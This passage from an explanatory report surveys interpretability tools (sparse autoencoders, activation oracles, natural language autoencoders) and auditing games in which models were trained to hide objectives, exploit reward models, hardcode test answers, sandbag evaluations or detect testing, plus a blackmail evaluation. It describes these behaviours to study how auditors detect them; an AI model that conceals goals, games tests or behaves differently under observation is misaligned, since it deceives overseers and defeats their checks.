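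Even a well-named feature may matter little to the model. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Some SAE features responded far more strongly when one particular name was the right answer. When Munigety switched off fifteen of them at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts, although a reader of the feature list would have concluded that it relied on them. Removing one feature did lower the preference for its name, but only by 0.7 logits, against an average margin of 3.7. The features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so most of the information was outside them.

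This result comes from one task on one small model. The removal test is still a good one, but it requires changing the model while it runs, so someone who receives only a list of features can't perform it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. It usually starts as a copy of the model it will read. The question contains placeholder tokens, and software adds the recorded activations at those positions. If r is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and h is the recorded one, the oracle continues from

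r + |r| × h / |h|

so h contributes its direction, at the same length as r. Karvonen and colleagues, who named the method in 2025, trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's hidden instructions.

An activation oracle's answers are fluent whether or not they are correct. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that were each hiding one of 20 words. Each oracle gave 6,000 answers, of which between 17% and 65% were correct, depending on the oracle. A calibrated oracle would be right on 80% of the answers to which it gave 80% confidence, but asking these oracles to state their confidence as a number did not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. One oracle, reading a model that hid the word "blue", reported 100% confidence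 in both a correct and an incorrect answer.

Asking the same question 20 times worked much better. In the "blue" example, 75% of the samples gave the correct answer and 10% gave the incorrect one. When the researchers instead had each oracle score the 20 candidate words, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled in the best case. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no list of candidates and must rely on repeated sampling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasings of the question also shifted their own oracles' scores by around 10%.

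Oracles can also miss what an auditor is looking for. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles were worst at naming a model's secret word when they had been trained on a copy with the same secret. On copies trained purely on the hinting game, an oracle built for the original Qwen3-8B named the word in 94% of tests. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it in 71%, and those trained on a copy with the same secret in only 35%. A linear probe could still detect the word inside the oracle. Given activations from a copy that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon".

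One plausible reason is that the oracle learns to ignore a word that appears in every training example, because that word never helps distinguish one correct answer from another. The gap was smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. The experiments cover one base model and five words, so until someone tests this more widely, an auditor who builds a specialised oracle would be wise to also run one trained on the original model.

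### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's paragraph-writing tool, which picked up the word "rabbit" before Claude had begun the second line of its couplet, is a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It needs neither a question nor a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study:

- The **verbaliser** receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description.
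- The **reconstructor** receives only that description and tries to produce the original activation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one where the activation came from, followed by one more multiplication.

The arrangement resembles a witness describing a face to a police artist. If the drawing looks like the face, the description must have contained enough information. Training minimises the reconstruction loss L, the average squared distance between each original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ:

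L = average of |h − ĥ|²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert the loss into the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the reconstructions' average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

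At first, the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore start by cutting texts off at random points, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the cut, and training both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on the guesses. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The verbaliser writes descriptions, and those that lead to better reconstructions become more likely, while a penalty keeps the writing from drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. By the end, the FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8.

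For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours. Reading activations also takes a lot of compute, at about 500 tokens of text per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read the activation at every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose which ones to read.

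### Checking the paragraphs

The reconstruction loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two halves of an NLA could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction barely got worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

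They also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. In the paragraph about the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled. Any activation made from text about mice might also simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

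Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but gave it hidden instructions that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't include any particular number. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

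Agreement with other tools is further evidence for NLA claims. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An analysis of SAE features also detected an answer ending in 91 before the call. The two methods mostly agreed across many examples, but NLA claims are often more specific than any SAE feature, so agreement on a broad theme is only weak evidence that the details are correct.

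The most convincing confirmation came from the training data rather than the activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA's text referred to that language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. An outsider without access to the training data could have suspected the same thing but not confirmed it.

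It is harder to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the NLA's text for any of those tokens referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude's own output never mentioned a test. They also counted two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) as aware, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence by itself.

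The interventions are better evidence. On all six evaluations where the researchers tried both, pushing the activations towards the idea of a test raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they rewrote. The measure can therefore show that one evaluation raises more suspicion than another, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time.

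### Confabulation

Researchers can check an NLA's description of the text a model was processing against the text itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. False details usually fit the theme, which makes them harder to spot. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA's text cited the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage did not mention.

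Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the paragraphs for several neighbouring tokens. Repetition is only weak evidence, though, because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context and can give rise to the same mistake. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

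The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in Anthropic's own NLAs, although that tendency had given reason to hope it would fall. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also found that, in each of the four NLAs Anthropic has released for open models, more than 75% of the claims either had no support in the text the model had read or directly contradicted it.

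One example is a text stating that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description reflected that the sentence was about somebody's real name but gave three different names, all wrong. The descriptions are still informative, since a second language model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

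The 75% figure measures agreement with the text, not with the model's computation. The first line of the couplet mentions a carrot but no rabbit, so a claim that the poem was about a rabbit would have counted as unsupported, even though it matched what Claude went on to write. The three invented names can't be explained this way. If the checkable claims are unreliable, readers have little reason to trust uncheckable ones about a model's private reasoning.

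Zhang and Turner showed that a good reconstruction score (FVE) does not guarantee plausible descriptions. They trained one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B normally and another with a warm start on deliberately false statements. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68, although 99.3% of the claims in the second NLA's descriptions were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues' figures imply a similar share, 7.4%, for Anthropic's released NLA for the same model.

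A few accurate words may provide most of the information needed to reconstruct an activation. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to invent everything else, and an NLA whose warm start covered only the end of the text still reached an FVE of 0.67. Training removes some kinds of useless text. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to identify any activation. False statements that vary with the text can help identify activations, so training doesn't remove them.

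Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation could point left, right, up or down. A description that narrows it to "left or right" is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards the verbaliser when the description helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either right or up, the description "left or right" lets the reconstructor work out that the activation points right.

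The table gives the share of claims that the text did not support, as judged by a language model.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for predicting text as before. Their claims were better supported, but in the best case three in five still had no support.

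### Whether another analyst would get the same answer

Two competent analysts can examine the same model and report different things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one such case, with a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in its scoring system. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose training text included documents about those errors helped auditors find the cause, while SAEs trained only on other text had no clear feature for the idea.

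The choice of layer matters as much. For the same model, an NLA that read a layer just before the midpoint often produced text about the scoring errors, but NLAs that read layers two-thirds of the way through did not. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, one oracle found the secret word 41% of the time from activations three-quarters of the way through the model, and 6% of the time from activations halfway through. Nobody knows the best layer in advance, and readers of a finished report can't tell how many layers the analyst tried.

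Interpretability methods can also find meaning where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard statistics found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where probes, SAEs and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An analyst can guard against this by running the same tool on a copy of the model with randomised weights. If the copy yields an equally good explanation, the original explanation is not evidence of what the trained model learned.

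Reading the network's own neurons, the units inside a feed-forward step, would avoid the disagreements that come from training a separate tool. Each neuron produces one number per token, and everyone who runs the same weights on the same input gets essentially the same numbers. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons one by one because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats and cars. SAEs became popular as a way to separate these unrelated responses.

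In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons which seem to respond to a tangle of unrelated things are mostly an illusion. Cammarata found that a neuron responding to both cat faces and car fronts was detecting a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as "one thing".

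Two studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model with the help of AI agents. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since a rough description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from an arbitrary one. When the descriptions had to replace a switched-off neuron token by token, they restored 73% of the recoverable performance.

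Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the model's running list of numbers in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron can still do different things on different occasions. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description based on the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John, so the reading still depends on whether the analyst looks at a neuron's inputs or its outputs.

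Some researchers remain unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

The number of neurons is a more practical obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for each token, so someone would have to summarise them, and the summary would again depend on the analyst's choices.

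### What recipients have to build or trust

Turning raw activations into readable statements requires a tool, and building one usually takes more than the activations. The logit lens needs the weights from the model's final multiplication. A probe needs labelled examples from the same layer, and an SAE needs a large collection of activations and the texts behind them. Oracles and NLAs normally start as copies of the model, so their builders need its weights. An authority that received only the activations from one disputed conversation could build almost none of these tools. If it also had the weights, it could at least start by examining individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons can be used to detect harmful text without any further training. They worked better than a keyword search but usually less well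 than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Outsiders can more easily borrow an interpreter for an open model. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone use NLAs that Anthropic trained for Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its standard limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 63 requests, or about half an hour. But Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs, including this Llama one, and found that 76% of the Llama NLA's claims lacked support. Anthropic has also published its code for training NLAs, which helps only people who have the weights of the model they want to read.

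Someone who receives only the finished statements has to trust whoever ran the tool, chose the layer and tokens, and decided which statements to pass on. An NLA samples its words at random, so a developer could run it ten times on the same activation and disclose the most flattering result. To catch this, the recipient would have to run the same NLA on the same activation, so the developer would have to share both. Sharing them might also reveal private text, since the NLA's statements sometimes quote the prompt word for word.

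Statements that a model did not consider something deserve the least trust. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and in some runs it wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA's paragraphs for the tokens right next to those remarks did not mention a test.

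## Whether access to internals helps auditors find faults

Nobody can score an audit of an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. If an auditor reports nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers therefore train a known fault into a model and ask auditors to investigate without telling them what it is. Some auditors get only a chat window, while others get activations, weights or training data. The researchers then count how many find the fault, and a tool's uplift is the difference it makes to that count.

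The number of planted flaws that auditors find means little without a record of false alarms, because an auditor who calls every model faulty will catch every faulty one. The number also applies to real models only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones, which recent studies give reason to doubt.

### A hidden objective and four teams

The best-known game of this kind appeared in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, report that its training text included invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless,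 such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor, were not. They report that further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to find that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

Four human teams investigated, and three found the cause. Those three had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This result does not establish that access to the weights helped, because the training data contained the Oxford documents, and a team might have found the cause by searching the data without examining the model's internals.

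Auditors could also learn something by querying the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that when the model in the original game had to continue a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour, 11.4% of samples revealed something about reward-model biases. At that rate, ten samples give about a 70% chance of at least one revealing answer, if the auditor thinks of the trick and the interface allows it. The trick stopped working in the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B and more thorough training against confessions. In that model, one feature of an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder (SAE) was active where the model exploited a bias. But the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical writing in the original Llama, so an auditor who didn't already know the answer might well have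 overlooked it.

### Separating the weights from the training data

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning.

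Even the interpretability tools may have worked because of the data. The SAE that helped those agents was the one trained on text that included the Oxford documents, so using it may have been an indirect way of searching the training data, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version of the game to test whether access to internals could be enough. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a paragraph, on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. They ran the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original game. Some agents with only the NLA and a chat window found the root cause. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found text describing the habit as a known reward-model bias.

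SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

This is the best evidence so far that internals can replace training data, but it has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights had already been trained on the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the scoring rules to credit reports that established the cause from internals. That seems fair, but it means their win rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. And the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them explain habits they had already noticed.

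Agents that could search only the early training text, where the Oxford documents were, often found them almost immediately, and having the NLA didn't help them. Agents with the complete training data did worse. They assumed that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training and spent most of their searches there.

### AuditBench

Results from one model with one hidden objective are weak evidence of how well auditing tools work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. One copy flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

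The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. Many copies then confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder method trained the copy to imitate evasive answers, and the tougher one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

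The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each model was audited 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,600 audits.

| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
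|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three simple prompting tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply), with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

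The three most successful tools are all black-box. They use the same techniques as the simple prompting tools, but a second model writes and runs a varied set of starting texts. They seem to work partly by getting the audited model to reproduce its training material. Having it continue plain text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. With the model that praises Anthropic researchers, the user-message tool produced messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such people.

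The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models. With the milder concealment, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents but left it roughly unchanged, at about 34%, on models trained on conversations. With the tougher concealment, they did worse than plain chat, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the tougher concealment, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

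Even the gain on the easiest group may be overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment. But the comparison was also partly unfair to the tools that use internals. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 general-purpose prompts, while the best black-box tools tried prompts written to suit the investigation. A behaviour that appears only with certain users may leave little trace in the activations for a general question.

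### Why good evidence may not help an auditor

Some tools produced relevant evidence that the agents failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the audits that offered the simple version of text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the start of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Much of the helper model's advantage came from doing this work for them.

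A tool can also take up time that the agent would have spent better elsewhere. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. Steering towards honesty was worse, because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

The hardest step is getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE listed a relevant clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A programming feature could mean many things, and its link to cheating would be obvious only to someone who already suspected cheating.

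SAEs did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. In one version of the model, auditors found the behaviour in one of 16 audits with plain chat and in eight with SAEs. They found it in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The internals contained useful evidence, but an auditor with good prompts could get it without access to them.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might use more of the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the choice of helper software may matter less as agents improve.

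### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Training a flaw into a model can change much else about it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) compared models that were given the same behaviour by different training methods. It began with models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which small models follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. *Pando*'s released models had lost some of their ordinary ability to chat, scoring about 86% of the original model's mark on a standard test, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's.

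Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens also tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities improved most. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Wang and colleagues then planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. An investigating agent's success again depended on how well the models had kept their original qualities.

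A crudely planted flaw can make a white-box tool look worse or better than it would on a real model. It can look better because training on a narrow set of documents sometimes leaves traces of their subject in a model's activations, even when the input is about something else. A tool can pick up these traces without revealing anything about the behaviour itself. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped only on document-trained models, so such traces may explain part of the gain.

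Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used no planted flaws. They ran models on prompts taken mostly from real user conversations, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected answers, and investigated the causes by editing the prompts. When describing a function called randomNum, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After an agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers.

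The researchers then tested whether internals help to predict the result of such an edit. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings made no difference. A weak auditor is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the disappointing results in AuditBench.

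Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast with planted flaws. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation. If the word "moon" keeps appearing when nobody has mentioned it, an auditor has an obvious lead. The cause of a natural error, such as the names "max" and "min", is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output almost always included both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For the edits that did change the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the NLA text in only 0.6% of cases.

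*Would this change your answer?* is a hard test for internals because the agent could read them but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded overwriting an activation and watching the result, a direct test of cause and effect, because it would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. An edited prompt could also explain every fault in the study, so queries were bound to do well. They are also cheap, at $1 to $2 per investigation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, cites Karvonen's work when it concludes that tools such as activation oracles have not yet given auditing agents clear gains.

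### An audit of stroke models through queries alone

Most of the automated decisions that people challenge come from models much smaller than a chatbot. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) followed up their work on simulated networks with models trained on real patient data from the International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 people in 36 countries. Liu and Yang trained eight models, from a logistic regression to a neural network, to predict death or dependency, or death alone, within six months. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

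Each flawed copy had one of these faults:

- It underestimated the risk for a particular group, cutting their predicted odds of a bad outcome to a little over a third.
- It reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that age, for example, appeared to protect patients.
- It added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without being told which models had a flaw. Its only tool was a calculator that returned predictions for any patient Astra described. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging before the first audit and had a program apply them.

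Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the effective result is 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

The false alarms are more troubling. Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% failed the preset check, which mostly required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were smaller than the threshold or limited to some patients. But 15% of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models.

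When Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in all but one audit. This ranking would be less helpful to a real auditor, who would not know whether the model had a planted flaw. In 11 of the 24 audits of clean models, the first problem listed was one that Liu and Yang could not find. Since every claim concerns the model's predictions, a program can at least check the list through further queries before a person reads it.

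Liu and Yang also tested whether the weights would help Astra describe a network, but only on the two clean neural networks. Astra wrote a surrogate of each network, and they calculated R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. It was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 through queries alone, so the weights added almost nothing to the description. Liu and Yang did not test whether the weights would have reduced the false alarms or revealed the one flaw that Astra missed.

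A conventional script found all 24 flaws without using a language model. But it was written to look for three known kinds of flaw, and it had a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, but its prompt did name the three kinds of problem, which an auditor of a real model might not know.

### When queries run out

These faults were also easy to hit. If a fault affects a share p of inputs, the chance that n random queries include at least one affected input is

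1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The underestimated groups contained 6% to 13% of the patients. Even at 6%, a random sample of 49 patients has a 95% chance of including someone from the group. If a fault in a chatbot appears on one prompt in a million, an auditor needs about three million prompts to have the same chance of triggering it. The auditor must also recognise the fault when it appears.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, before most of these experiments were done. Auditors who can only query a model have to guess which inputs matter. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer. An auditor who can retrain the model can look for dangerous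 abilities that it does not normally display. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see what they call outside-the-box information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, noting that queries show how a system will behave and that deeper access carries more risk. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient, and the later experiments help to show when deeper access is needed.

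Queries are weakest at finding faults that appear only in response to rare triggers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that queries did not reveal a model's hidden loyalty unless auditors already knew whom it favoured, whereas checking the training data turned up the examples that had caused it. The result supports Casper and colleagues' criticism of black-box audits, but not necessarily their hopes for internals, because activations depend on the input. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the activations may look as normal as the answers.

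Some secrets can be detected even on unrelated prompts. The NLA in the Marks game sometimes named the Oxford study in response to general questions, such as what the model's hidden goal was. But that model acted on its objective in many kinds of everyday answers, and a flaw with a narrow trigger may leave less to find. In principle, auditors could avoid this problem by examining the weights, which are the same for every input, but the backdoor detector that Kabra and colleagues built works only on networks of about 2,000 weights.

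**Behaviour that changes under test** is a problem even when auditors choose the right questions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on ability tests. The auditors misjudged most of the models. When they queried the models, harmless quirks made sound ones look suspicious. Linear probes did better, but similar quirks set off false alarms. Training the models a little further worked best. A single correct example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of every model that had been holding back. Some sound models improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had hidden anything.

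The ability to change the model helped most in that game. Most of the discouraging results for white-box tools come from experiments in which auditors could only read internals, or could change them only in ways the researchers had set up in advance.

*Pando* tested whether the value of internals depends on **how a model explains itself**. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model gave honest reasons, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When it gave no reasons or misleading ones, gradient-based methods became more useful. This fits the intuition that internals matter more when a model's own account is unreliable. However, the missing reasons were partly a side effect of training. Wang and colleagues found that a released *Pando* model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reason even when asked for one, whereas an ordinary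 chatbot would have given one.

Deeper access does not solve every auditing problem. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that many important faults appear only after release, when users and data change. Outside researchers and civil society groups are well placed to notice these faults but usually have only black-box access. The paper also cites the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer answered that the scores met a different standard of fairness, and access to the weights could not have settled which standard was right.

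Access to internals should help most when an auditor suspects a fault that ordinary queries are unlikely to trigger, or wants to know why a model did something and can't find out by editing the prompt. This describes a large language model that may be hiding something far better than it describes a stroke model with 25 inputs. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of asking whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Interpretability tools are among the few ways to investigate such a question, but with nothing else to check them against, an auditor would struggle to notice if they were wrong.

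## What internals reveal about prompts and training data

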